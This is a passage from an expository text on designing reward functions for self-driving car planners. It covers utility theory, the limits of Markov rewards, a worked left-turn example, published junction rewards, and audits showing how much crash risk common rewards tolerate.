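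The defence is strong, but it only supports giving each whole drive a number. The four conditions allow that number to depend in any way on progress, jerk or anything else, so it doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the terms. The square-root score is a valid utility, and so is a score that falls to zero when the car hits someone.

Skalse and Abate show that if people care only about the average total of each term, such as average progress and average delay, then any single reward that ranks all policies as they would must be equivalent to a weighted sum of those terms. The case for a weighted sum therefore depends on whether people care only about these averages or also about which outcomes occur together.

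### Additive independence

Multiattribute utility theory, the study of preferences over outcomes with several aspects, has an exact condition for adding. The standard text is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, who draw on it, define the condition like this. Attributes are additively independent if a person is indifferent between any two prospects that give each attribute, taken separately, the same probabilities. How the attributes combine must make no difference. The condition holds exactly when utility can take the form

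u = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

with one function for each attribute. These functions may be curved, as square roots are, so a weighted sum of the raw attributes needs additive independence and straight-line functions as well.

Bacchus and Grove use health and wealth to illustrate preferences that a weighted sum cannot express. Someone values having both at 5, health alone at 2, wealth alone at 1 and neither at 0, so wealth is worth more to them when they are healthy. An even chance of both or neither is worth 2.5 on average, while an equal chance of each of the four combinations is worth only 2. A weighted sum would value the two gambles equally, because the chances of health and of wealth are one half in each.

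Passing a cyclist breaks the condition more severely. Suppose a car can pass fast or slowly and leave a wide or narrow gap. The table compares a reward that adds 4 points for speed and subtracts 6 for a narrow gap with the utilities people might assign. All the numbers are invented.

| How the car passes | Added score | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, wide gap | 4 | 10 |
| Slow, wide gap | 0 | 8 |
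| Slow, narrow gap | −6 | 6 |
| Fast, narrow gap | −2 | −20 |

A careful planner passes fast when the gap is wide and slows down when it is narrow. A reckless planner does the reverse. If wide and narrow gaps are equally common, both planners average −1 on the added score. No other choice of points would give them different averages, because each planner passes fast half the time and leaves a narrow gap half the time. On people's utilities, however, the careful planner averages 8 and the reckless one −6.

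Multiplying the terms doesn't solve this either. *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) uses a weaker condition called utility independence. An attribute is utility independent if people's preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. When every group of attributes meets this condition, utility must be either a sum or a product. Jerk might meet it, since most passengers prefer a smooth ride however late they are. Speed past a cyclist doesn't, because fast is better when the gap is wide and worse when it is narrow. A product of positive factors would rank fast and slow the same way at every gap.

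The usual fix is to put the combination inside one term. For example, Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 reward for junctions has a clearance penalty that grows with speed. But the engineer has to know which combinations matter, and four terms make six pairs, while ten make 45.

Attributes that aren't independent in general may be independent once something else is fixed. Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence, and it gives utility the form f(X, Z) + g(Y, Z), where Z is what stays fixed. If Z is the type of road, X is progress and Y is jerk, the engineer can still add progress and jerk, but with different functions or weights for each type of road. This formally justifies changing the trade-off between progress and jerk near a school.

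### Pricing everything in money

Even where adding the terms makes sense, someone has to choose the weights, and metres, seconds and jerk have no natural common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. The engineer would value each outcome at what people would pay to gain or avoid it, and the reward would be the expected net gain to everyone affected. Every term would then be in dollars, so the engineer could add them without further weights.

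They found this easier than they had expected for some outcomes, including death. Government agencies already use a value of statistical life, which prices small changes in the risk of dying, not any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. That is the total 100,000 people would pay to prevent one death on average if each paid $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of being killed.

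A price like this can show that a weight is badly chosen. Suppose a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so 30 seconds is worth about 17 cents. Counting only deaths, saving that time is worth an extra risk of up to about 1 in 70 million. Under the reward with the 10,000-point penalty, saving the same 30 seconds was worth a 0.3% risk of a crash. Even if only one crash in a hundred were fatal, that would be about 2,000 times the risk of death allowed under the money-based reward.

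Many other outcomes of driving have no established price. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar value on a household robot's mishaps, such as scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Frightening a cyclist is at least as hard to price. How much people would pay also depends on how much money they have, so a reward based on what each person would pay would give more weight to a rich passenger's delay than to a poor pedestrian's.

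Money also isn't the same as utility. Skalse and Abate note that most people would choose a guaranteed $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million, though the gamble is worth $100,000 more on average. An agent whose reward adds up dollars would take the gamble. The difference hardly matters for a large company's repair bills, but it could matter a great deal to someone facing a serious injury.

Putting every term in a common unit doesn't solve the problem of interactions either. If the engineer sets one price for speed and another for a narrow gap, the two planners that pass the cyclist still score the same. The engineer has to price results such as injury and fright instead, and the planner must then predict those results from speed and gap together.

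Adding up dollars across everyone affected also ignores who bears the losses. A gain of $2 for the passenger outweighs a loss of $1 for the cyclist, even though the cyclist never agreed to the trip. Krügel and Uhl's respondents, who would accept some risk to benefit others, may not consider such an exchange fair.

Skalse and Abate describe a theoretical argument for adding utilities across people. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group has its own utility and is indifferent between two prospects whenever they give each member the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This gives a better reason to add the passenger's interests to the cyclist's than any available for adding metres to jerk. However, it doesn't determine the weights, and the sum doesn't reflect how unequally the members fare.

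### Adding up over time

A return adds rewards over time as well as across terms. Most driving rewards are Markov rewards, meaning that the reward at each step doesn't depend on anything earlier in the drive. The four conditions of expected-utility theory guarantee a utility for the whole drive, but they don't guarantee that a Markov reward can express it. Bowling and colleagues note that calculating each step's contribution to that utility may require remembering everything that has happened.

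They prove that a Markov reward needs a fifth condition. An event now may shrink the differences in value between possible continuations, all by the same factor, as a discount does, but it may not change which continuation is better. A passenger with a train to catch breaks this condition by preferring a fast, rough ride to a slow, smooth one while the train is within reach, but the smooth ride once a traffic jam has made them miss it. The engineer can fix this by including the time left until the train departs in the situation that the reward measures.

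The same limit applies to caution about risk. An engineer might want additional reward to count less as the total rises, so that the car avoids gambles. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can do this across all possible drives, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank every drive the same way, their returns can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward adds up to the square root of total progress unless the car also tracks its running total. A selection rule that scores complete plans can take the square root directly. For training, Abel and colleagues caution against rewards that depend on the full history, because the number of possible histories grows quickly, but one running total adds little complexity.

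Some goals concern consistency between situations. Suppose a road narrows to one lane at a bridge, and residents would accept a car that gives way when coming from the north and goes first from the south, or one that does the reverse. They don't want a car that always gives way or one that never does. If both accepted conventions earn the top score, giving way and going first must be equally good at each end, so a car that always gives way also earns the top score. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can single out the two acceptable policies in a case with this structure.

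Such cases are common, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for worlds that typically had four situations and three actions, and checked whether any reward could make exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward. They also proved that a goal may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Real driving involves far more situations than these worlds, so the experiment doesn't show how often a driving engineer would encounter this problem.

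At the bridge, the engineer can choose one convention. Skalse and Abate confirm that for any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, there is a Markov reward that makes it the best. They don't think this is enough, because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

Keeping several rewards separate can express goals that a weighted sum cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a set of separate rewards can always pick out a chosen group of fixed policies, including the two at the bridge. Bowling and colleagues reply that any goal that needs separate rewards breaks at least one of their five conditions. The bridge goal breaks the condition about time, but residents who want a predictable car have little reason to care about that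 condition.

The last kind of goal concerns what the car could have done. Good drivers go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. If a car passes a parked van too fast and nobody steps out, a reward based only on outcomes doesn't penalize it. The engineer can add a term that compares stopping distance with visible distance, but stopping distance depends on the road. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a goal in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments, except in trivial cases. A term written for dry tarmac will allow the same speed on ice unless the engineer also includes the road's grip as an input.

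## Worked example: entering an intersection

A self-driving car has stopped at a junction without traffic lights, in a country that drives on the right. Its route turns left, across the oncoming lane. The nearest oncoming car is 90 metres away and appears to be travelling at 18 metres per second (65 km/h), so it should arrive in 5 seconds. Others follow it, and the lane won't be clear for 20 seconds. The planner can turn in front of the first car or wait until all the oncoming cars have passed. The numbers in this example are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

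The reward subtracts 1 point for each second the car waits, 1 point for each second it delays another driver, and 10,000 points for a crash. The planner's prediction software estimates the crash risk of turning now at 0.001 and predicts that the oncoming driver would lose 2 seconds by slowing down. Turning once the road is clear carries no risk. The table shows how many points each option loses.

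| Option | Waiting | Crash risk × penalty | Delay to others | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then turn | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Go now | 0 | 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 | 2 | 12 |

So the car goes. It would go at any crash penalty below 18,000, where both options lose 20 points. At the original penalty, it would wait if the risk were above 0.0018, if the road were going to clear within 12 seconds, or if the penalty for each second of the other driver's time were more than 5 points.

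The crash risk is the least certain of these inputs. If it is really 0.002, the expected penalty for going is 22 and the car should have waited. Telling a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.002 takes a lot of data, since 10,000 such turns would produce about 10 crashes at the lower risk and 20 at the higher.

Even if the prediction is exactly right, few people would be happy with the decision. Someone who made ten such turns a week would crash about once every two years.

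### Raising the penalty

An engineer might decide that this person should crash at most once a century. At ten turns a week, that is one crash in 52,000 turns. Going now saves 18 points before counting the crash risk, so the crash penalty has to be about 18 × 52,000 = 936,000 points. The engineer rounds it up to 1 million. Going now then loses 1,002 points, so the car waits.

But suppose the prediction software never outputs a risk below 0.0001. A cautious engineer may have set this floor, or the training data may contain too few crashes to support smaller estimates. Now a much safer gap appears, with a true risk of one in a million, though going would still delay someone by 2 seconds. The software outputs 0.0001, so the penalty for going is 100 + 2 = 102.

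Whether the car takes this gap depends on how far ahead it plans. Waiting 20 seconds for a clear road adds a penalty of 20, and turning then adds another 100, because the software reports 0.0001 even for an empty road. A planner that counts all of this compares 120 for waiting with 102 for turning now, so it turns. A planner that looks only 8 seconds ahead counts at most 8 for staying where it is, because the eventual turn falls outside those 8 seconds. Since 8 is less than 102, it stays. It makes the same comparison a moment later, so it never turns, even when the road is empty and the penalty for turning is 100.

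At the original penalty, the short horizon does much less harm. The planner would still pass up the first gap, since 8 is less than 12, but on an empty road the floor would add only 1 point and the car would turn. The car gets stuck only when the high penalty, the floor and the short horizon are combined, so an engineer who checks them one at a time could easily miss the fault.

A discount factor can have the same effect as a short horizon. If each second counts for 99% of the one before, the total penalty for waiting for ever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. This is less than 102, so a planner with no fixed horizon also stays put. The total also depends on the time step. With five steps a second, a penalty of 0.2 per step and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the total penalty for waiting for ever is only 20.

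A better fix is to add an estimate of the penalties that remain when the horizon ends. After 8 seconds of waiting, the car still has 12 seconds to wait and a turn to make, so the total penalty for staying put is again 8 + 12 + 100 = 120. Raising the waiting penalty to 13 points per second would make the car take the gap, because 8 seconds of waiting would add up to 104 points. But the car would then accept thirteen times as much jerk or crash risk to save a second everywhere else.

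Some designers directly penalise standing still. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, trained a planner on a simulated left turn using a reward with terms for collisions, standing still and the gap to other vehicles. They used brain recordings from 20 people in a driving simulator to predict which scenes were likely to provoke a strong brain response in a human driver, and added a penalty for those scenes. They report that this penalty improved collision avoidance. However, they timed the brain responses from the moment a car in front braked, so the penalty may capture surprise at sudden braking better than the difficulty of judging a gap.

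### A published reward for junctions

The crash penalty in a real training reward can be much smaller than either one in the example. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) gave their simulated car 1 point for getting through an intersection, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crash therefore loses as many points as 200 seconds of waiting. A car that crashes also misses the point for success, so it ends up 11 points worse off than one that gets through in the same time. Saving 10 seconds is worth half a point, which offsets about 4.5 percentage points of extra crash risk. With the 10,000-point penalty in the example, saving 10 seconds would offset 0.1 percentage points.

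The planners that Isele and colleagues trained crashed far less often than this exchange rate might suggest. The best planner crashed about once in 10,000 left turns and took 5.2 seconds on average. The rule they tested for comparison, which was based on time to collision and used the lowest safety threshold that avoided every crash, took 7.0 seconds.

The difference was much larger when the car had to cross six lanes of heavy traffic. The rule still never crashed, but it got across within the 20-second limit only 39% of the time. It waited for every car to clear its path, including cars in distant lanes that would have passed before it got there. The trained planner got across 98% of the time but crashed in 0.84% of attempts, or about one in 120, so neither the rule nor the planner would be acceptable on such a road.

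The reward had no term for safety margin or courtesy, and one planner learned to save time by pulling out very close behind passing cars. The researchers noted that they didn't drive this way themselves. They thought it could be useful in dense traffic but warned that too much of it would confuse and disrupt other drivers.

### Changing the plan halfway across

Soon after the car sets off, stopping is no longer safe or sensible. Suppose the oncoming lane begins 6 metres beyond the stop line, and the car's rear bumper clears the lane once the car has travelled 14 metres. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it has travelled t² metres after t seconds and is moving at 2t metres per second. It clears the lane after √14 seconds, or about 3.7 seconds.

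If the car brakes at 4 m/s² after t seconds, it needs another t²/2 metres to stop. It can stop before the oncoming lane only if t² + t²/2 is at most 6, so it must brake within the first 2 seconds. During the remaining 1.7 seconds, it is too late to stop before the lane.

Suppose that 2 seconds into the turn, about halfway through, the planner finds that the oncoming car is doing 22 metres per second instead of 18. It will arrive 4.1 seconds after the turn began, not 5, so the self-driving car would clear the lane with only about a third of a second to spare. The self-driving car can continue, with a crash risk of 0.004, or brake hard and stop with its nose at the edge of the lane. Braking still has a crash risk of 0.002, because the oncoming driver may swerve or someone behind may run into the stopped car. It also adds a 6-point penalty for the jolt and another 15 seconds of waiting. The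 oncoming driver will slow down either way, so the penalty for that doesn't affect the choice.

| Option | Jerk | Waiting | Crash risk × 10,000 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 6 | 15 | 20 | 41 |
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The car continues, although this doubles the risk of a crash. Without the jerk term, braking would have won by 35 to 40. The term is meant to give passengers a pleasant ride, but here it makes the car choose the option more likely to injure them. A squared-jerk penalty makes this kind of error more likely, because it grows fastest in the hard braking that an emergency needs.

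The waiting term contributes more than the jerk term, and removing it would also make the car brake. Neither weight looks unreasonable in ordinary driving. Most people would accept a 6-point penalty for a jolt when the alternative is arriving 6 seconds later. That penalty is harder to justify when the alternative is a 0.0006 increase in crash risk, which is also penalized by 6 points.

A crash penalty between 10,500 and 18,000 would fix both decisions, because the car brakes at any penalty above 10,500 and takes the original gap at any penalty below 18,000. At 12,000, for example, it sets off (14 against 20) and then brakes (45 against 48). But this range depends on the other penalties. If the penalty for the jolt were 25 points, the car would brake only at crash penalties above 20,000, which are too high for it to have set off.

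Another approach is to prevent the planner from reversing a decision to go. Isele and colleagues compared a planner that could accelerate, slow down or hold its speed at every moment with one that could only wait or go, and couldn't stop again once it had chosen to go. The wait-or-go planner crashed less often at four of the five kinds of junction. On the six-lane road, for example, it crashed in 0.84% of attempts, compared with 1.37% for the other planner. The choice of when to leave was also easier to learn. However, a real car still has to be able to brake if the oncoming car is faster than expected. The other cars in these tests could also brake to help avoid a crash.

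A driver can also split the turn in two by moving to the middle of the junction and waiting there. The courteous car that Sun and colleagues simulated did this, and turned only after the oncoming driver had passed at full speed. In the example, a car that starts from the edge of the oncoming lane covers 8 metres instead of 14 and clears the lane in 2.8 seconds instead of 3.7, so it can safely use shorter gaps.

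### The gaps people accept

Traffic researchers describe human decisions at junctions by the critical gap, the gap in traffic, in seconds, above which a driver is likely to go. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives critical gaps for drivers at a stop sign of about 6 seconds for crossing a road and 4 seconds for merging into it.

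*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) studied left turns much like the one in the example. It analysed 1,878 turns by 16 drivers aged 22 to 34 in a simulator. Each time the driver stopped at the line, an oncoming car appeared 4, 5 or 6 seconds and 90, 120 or 150 metres away. The drivers went first in 47% of the turns. When the car was both 4 seconds and 90 metres away, they went first in only 11 of roughly 200 turns.

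The 5-second gap in the example therefore falls in the range where people disagree, and the same person may take it once and refuse it the next time. A reward that scores going at 12 and waiting at 20 produces the same decision every time. The simulator also makes the comparison less reliable. Nobody could get hurt, so some drivers may have taken gaps they would refuse on a road.

Distance affected the drivers' choices even when the time gap stayed the same. A car that is 5 seconds and 150 metres away is travelling at 30 metres per second, while one that is 5 seconds and 90 metres away is travelling at 18. On average, the drivers were more willing to turn in front of the faster car, perhaps because distance is easier to judge than speed. A reward whose crash penalty rises with speed would favour turning in front of the slower car, which may well be the better choice. A planner trained to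 copy these drivers would also copy their greater willingness to turn in front of the faster car.

People also accept shorter gaps after a long wait. *Modeling Behavior of U-Turning Vehicles at the Median Opening* describes an earlier study in which drivers who had waited 21 to 30 seconds to make a U-turn took shorter gaps than those who had waited 11 to 20. Drivers who had waited 1 to 10 seconds differed little from those who had waited 11 to 20. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) models the critical gap as depending on how long drivers feel they have waited and on the types of vehicle involved.

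The reward in the example penalizes every second of waiting equally, and only future penalties affect the planner's choice. The planner can still accept more risk after a long wait, as human drivers do, if it uses the wait to update its estimate of traffic. When the expected remaining wait is 20 seconds, it accepts a risk of up to (20 − 2) / 10,000 = 0.0018. If no good gap appears for half a minute, it may reasonably raise its estimate of the remaining wait to 40 seconds, and it then accepts a risk of up to 0.0038. Some apparent impatience in human drivers may be the same reasoning. The planner with an 8-second horizon can't make this adjustment, because it never counts more than 8 seconds of waiting.

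Some of the variation in the gaps drivers accept is probably due to temper. *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior* reports a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, in which drivers the researchers had made angry accepted left-turn gaps of 5.06 seconds on average, compared with 5.97 seconds for the others. Few passengers would want a planner to reproduce that difference. An engineer can use measured gaps to notice when a planner is far outside the human range, but a close match doesn't prove that the planner's decisions are good.

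### Edging forward to see

So far we have assumed that the planner has the positions of all the other cars. If a parked lorry hides part of the oncoming lane, the road may look empty when it isn't, and the car's sensors can detect what is behind the lorry only if the car moves forward.

Isele and colleagues tested this with simulated left turns across two lanes. They doubled the traffic, placed obstructions beside the road and gave the car 60 seconds to get through. With 30-metre obstructions, the car crashed in 29% of attempts when its planner could only wait or go. When the planner could also creep forward, the car crashed in 7% of attempts, and successful turns took about 12 seconds. With the time-to-collision rule and creeping added, the car never crashed, but it took about 29 seconds and ran out of time in 16% of attempts. The other cars couldn't brake, so the crash rates are probably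 higher than the same driving would produce on a real road.

If crashes happen at the average time and there is no discounting, these results give the creeping planner a training reward of about −0.37 per attempt and the rule about −0.84. The planner, which crashes one time in fourteen, therefore scores higher than the rule, which never crashes. Raising the crash penalty from 10 to about 17 reverses the order, although a planner trained with that penalty would presumably drive differently.

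Edging forward can also reveal what another driver will do. Suppose the risk of 0.001 in the first calculation is an average over two kinds of driver. Four in five are attentive, and turning in front of one carries a risk of 0.0002. The other one in five is distracted, and the risk is 0.0042. The car could edge forward, losing 3 points for the delay, and learn from the driver's reaction which kind is coming. It would then turn in front of an attentive driver, for an expected loss of 4 points, and wait 20 seconds for a distracted one.

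3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.2

This beats the 12 for going immediately, and the crash risk falls from 0.001 to 0.00016. The reward needs no special term to produce this behavior, as long as the planner works out in advance what it could learn by edging forward and edging forward is safe.

Working this out in advance is too slow for realistic driving, where both cars can move in countless ways. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, therefore rewarded learning directly:

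r = H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ · r_goal

b is the planner's current estimate of how likely the other driver is to be attentive or distracted, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The last term is the car's ordinary reward, including collision avoidance, and λ is its weight. If the estimate starts at 50/50 and moves to 90% for one type of driver, H falls from 0.69 to 0.33, which adds about 0.37 to the reward. If the car stays still and the estimate doesn't change, the first part of the reward is zero.

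With this reward, the simulated car edged into the intersection to see how the other driver reacted. Sadigh and colleagues then tested the car on eight people aged 21 to 26 in a driving simulator. Each participant drove both attentively and while playing a phone game, and met both the probing car and one that only watched. Attentive drivers tended to slow down and let the probing car through. When the driver was distracted, the probing car stopped and even backed up to make room. The probing car identified both kinds of driver more accurately than the watching car.

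In a separate experiment in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) added a term to a car's reward for the human driver going first at a junction. The car backed up slightly so that the driver would go. In simulator tests with ten drivers, significantly more went first than when the car had its ordinary reward.

The researchers rewarded an effect on the other driver, and the planner found a movement that produced it without a hand-written rule for creeping or reversing. Neither behaviour was a case of the planner exploiting a badly written reward, and both could be useful when two cautious drivers are each waiting for the other. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), which combined the two lines of work, reports that probing also made driving more efficient.

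The information term can still reward probing that loses more points than it gains. In the calculation above, if the penalty for edging forward were 5 points instead of 3, the total would be 12.2 and the car would do better to go immediately. A large enough information bonus would make it probe anyway. The probing reward also has no penalty for making an attentive driver brake. Sadigh and colleagues didn't test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that a defensive driver might become more aggressive in response.

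If a planner predicts that attentive drivers will brake, it will calculate a lower crash risk for pulling out in front of them and take shorter gaps. In the example, only the 2 points for delay discourage this. Sadigh and colleagues found that their planner could merge in front of a human driver to make them slow down, or to reach its own goal faster.

Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled its cars for a software update, partly because they struggled at intersections where police officers or city workers were directing traffic by hand. The article doesn't connect the problem to a reward function. The cars could just as well have failed to recognise or interpret hand signals, so the recall isn't evidence that a badly chosen weight caused the behaviour.

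## Testing a reward before training

An engineer can find many faults in a reward with little more than arithmetic before training a planner on it. Knox and colleagues set out eight checks for driving rewards, which the table reorders into a sequence a designer could follow. A reward that fails a check marked "fault" needs changing, and one that fails a check marked "warning" needs a closer look.

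| Check | Question to ask | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | Does the description give the reward, the discount factor, the time step and what ends a drive? | Warning |
| Missing terms | Does the reward ignore an outcome people care about? | Fault |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Warning |
| Unsafe shaping | Does any term reward a method of driving well instead of the result? | Fault |
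| Preference ordering | Does the reward rank two drives the way nearly everyone would? | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | How often can a car crash before staying parked scores better? | Fault |
| Loopholes | Does a bad habit of the trained car raise its return? | Fault |
| Trial-and-error tuning | Did the designer adjust the weights until the trained car looked right? | Warning |

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on training cars with rewards. They studied 10 closely, usually by writing to the researchers. They first released the survey in 2021, so the rewards in it are at least five years old.

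### Writing the reward out in full

Only one of the 10 publications gave the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions in full. These details can change which behavior scores highest. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, after which the drive continues. A car that hits another and still reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 for never moving. If collisions ended the drive, the same car would score −0.75.

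Li and colleagues advise designers to define a successful drive first and then add only the terms they need, because extra terms make the weights harder to tune and can obscure the goal. Published rewards more often leave out terms they need. Knox and colleagues listed eight things a driving reward should cover, including fuel, wear and obeying the law, and judged that all 10 rewards lacked at least one. They admit this judgement is subjective.

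To find reward shaping, an engineer can ask whether anyone would care about a term if the drive's results stayed the same. For example, few people would care how straight a car steers if that didn't change the results. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, and another two arguably did. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a reason to think the shaping was safe.

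### Comparing two drives

People find it hard to score a drive but often easy to say which of two is better, so the preference-ordering check relies on comparisons. The engineer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way, estimates the return of each, and checks that the better drive has the higher return.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the 10 rewards, since a crash seemed impossible in the task for the other one. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked car.

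One of the seven came from a planner called CIRL. Its reward adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that penalty in a sixth of a second. A successful 1 km drive scores 36,000. The drive that ends in the crash gains 18,000 on the way, then loses 100 for the collision and 1,000 for an assumed second in the oncoming lane. Its total is 16,900, while the parked car scores 0.

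These calculations ignore discounting, but including it wouldn't help here. CIRL's discount factor is 0.9 for each tenth of a second, so a crash 30 seconds ahead has almost no weight when the car sets off.

A reward that passes the test with one pair of drives may fail with another. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the reward penalises every moment without progress, a long enough wait loses more points than driving into the obstacle. An engineer should therefore also compare waiting with crashing, using the longest wait the car is likely to face.

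### How much crash risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a certain crash below staying parked and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, the engineer adds a third drive, one that reaches the destination, and asks how often the car must succeed for driving to score as well as staying parked. If p is the share of drives that succeed and G is the return, the two are equal when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

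This value of p is the indifference point. Rearranging gives the number of successful drives for each crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(parked))

Since the crash happens halfway, each failed drive adds half a route to the distance:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + ½) × route length

Suppose each kilometre earns 1 point, a crash loses C points and staying parked earns 0. On a route of L kilometres, success earns L and a crash halfway earns L/2 − C. There are then (C − L/2) / L = C/L − ½ successful drives per crash, and the distance is

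(C/L − ½ + ½) × L = C

The route length cancels out, so the reward is indifferent at one crash every C kilometres. With a penalty of 50, a car that crashes every 50 km scores as well as a parked one, and any safer car scores better. Someone who drove 15,000 km a year in such a car would crash 300 times. (The calculation assumes that C is more than half the route length. With a smaller penalty, even the drive that crashes beats staying parked.)

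Only two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below staying parked. One was the junction reward that Isele and colleagues used. Knox and colleagues estimate that its returns are 0.8 for a successful turn, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for standing still until the 20-second time limit. With these returns, a car that crashes once for about every five successful turns, or once every 0.11 km, scores the same on average as one that stands still.

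The time limit affects this result considerably. If it were 60 seconds, as in the tests with blocked views, standing still would score −3 and the figure would fall to about 0.05 km. A longer limit makes more crashes acceptable under the reward, although crashing is no less harmful. This is one reason to write down what ends a drive before calculating anything else.

The other reward came from LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds, and was the strictest of the nine. It subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a crash at v metres per second. On a 40-metre route at an average of 1.35 metres per second, success scores about −31, standing still −120 and a crash −2,342. The car then needs about 25 successful drives per crash, which comes to one crash every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints the crash return as −515.71, which leaves out the speed part of the penalty, but the published indifference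 point includes it.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported crash. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even the LeTS-Drive reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as that teenager would have. That puts the drunk teenager at roughly 2,000 km per crash. They assumed that drinking multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would travel about 75,000 km per crash. In the simple reward above, C would have to be 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and 75,000 to match the sober one.

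The comparison is rough, but its flaws are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. Police reports leave out many scrapes that a simulator would count. The two routes just described are short and difficult, so each kilometre is riskier than on an average road. One of the other rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The test also measures the crash risk that a reward permits. A trained planner may crash much less often than that, because avoiding crashes also raises its return. But an engineer who used one of these nine rewards to decide whether a car was safe enough to drive would approve some very unsafe cars.

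### The objection that the car won't move

A high crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive, so designers have a reason to keep it low. Suppose an untrained car crashes every 100 metres, and the reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 2,000 for a crash. The car earns a tenth of a point between crashes, so it quickly learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

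*DriveMind* (2025) reports a similar failure in a baseline planner whose only reward term was a penalty of 1 for a collision. The car barely moved. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because standing still was the best policy under a reward that gave nothing for progress. Another baseline with large safety penalties did drive, though often too cautiously, which supports the objection more directly.

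Knox and colleagues reply that the size of the penalty that stops the car from moving depends on the car's current skill, while the harm done by a crash stays the same. The true reward should therefore keep the high penalty. Engineers can get the car moving by starting with a planner that already drives fairly well, or by training with a low penalty and raising it to the true value as the car improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping and doesn't affect the final ranking of policies. The argument is sound, but Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that cars can learn well this way.

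No later audit seems to have repeated the risk calculation on newer rewards. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues sorts reward terms and criticises how designers combine them. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tallies the terms for planners trained in the CARLA driving simulator. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, but they consider the checks hard to apply by hand, especially the search for behaviour that a reward accidentally encourages. They suggest starting with software that generates dangerous scenes automatically.

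Small crash penalties are still in use. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give simulated cars 0.25 points for each waypoint they reach. Hitting another vehicle at 10 metres per second subtracts at most 2 points, as much as the car earns from eight waypoints. The penalty depends on a weight drawn at random between 0 and 1, so it can be close to zero.

### Why watching the trained car is a weak test

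Many designers skip these calculations. They train a planner, watch it drive, adjust the weights and repeat until they like the result. All eight teams that described their reward design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

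The behavior the designer sees depends on the training procedure as well as the reward. To separate the two, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent not hungry during training. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again.

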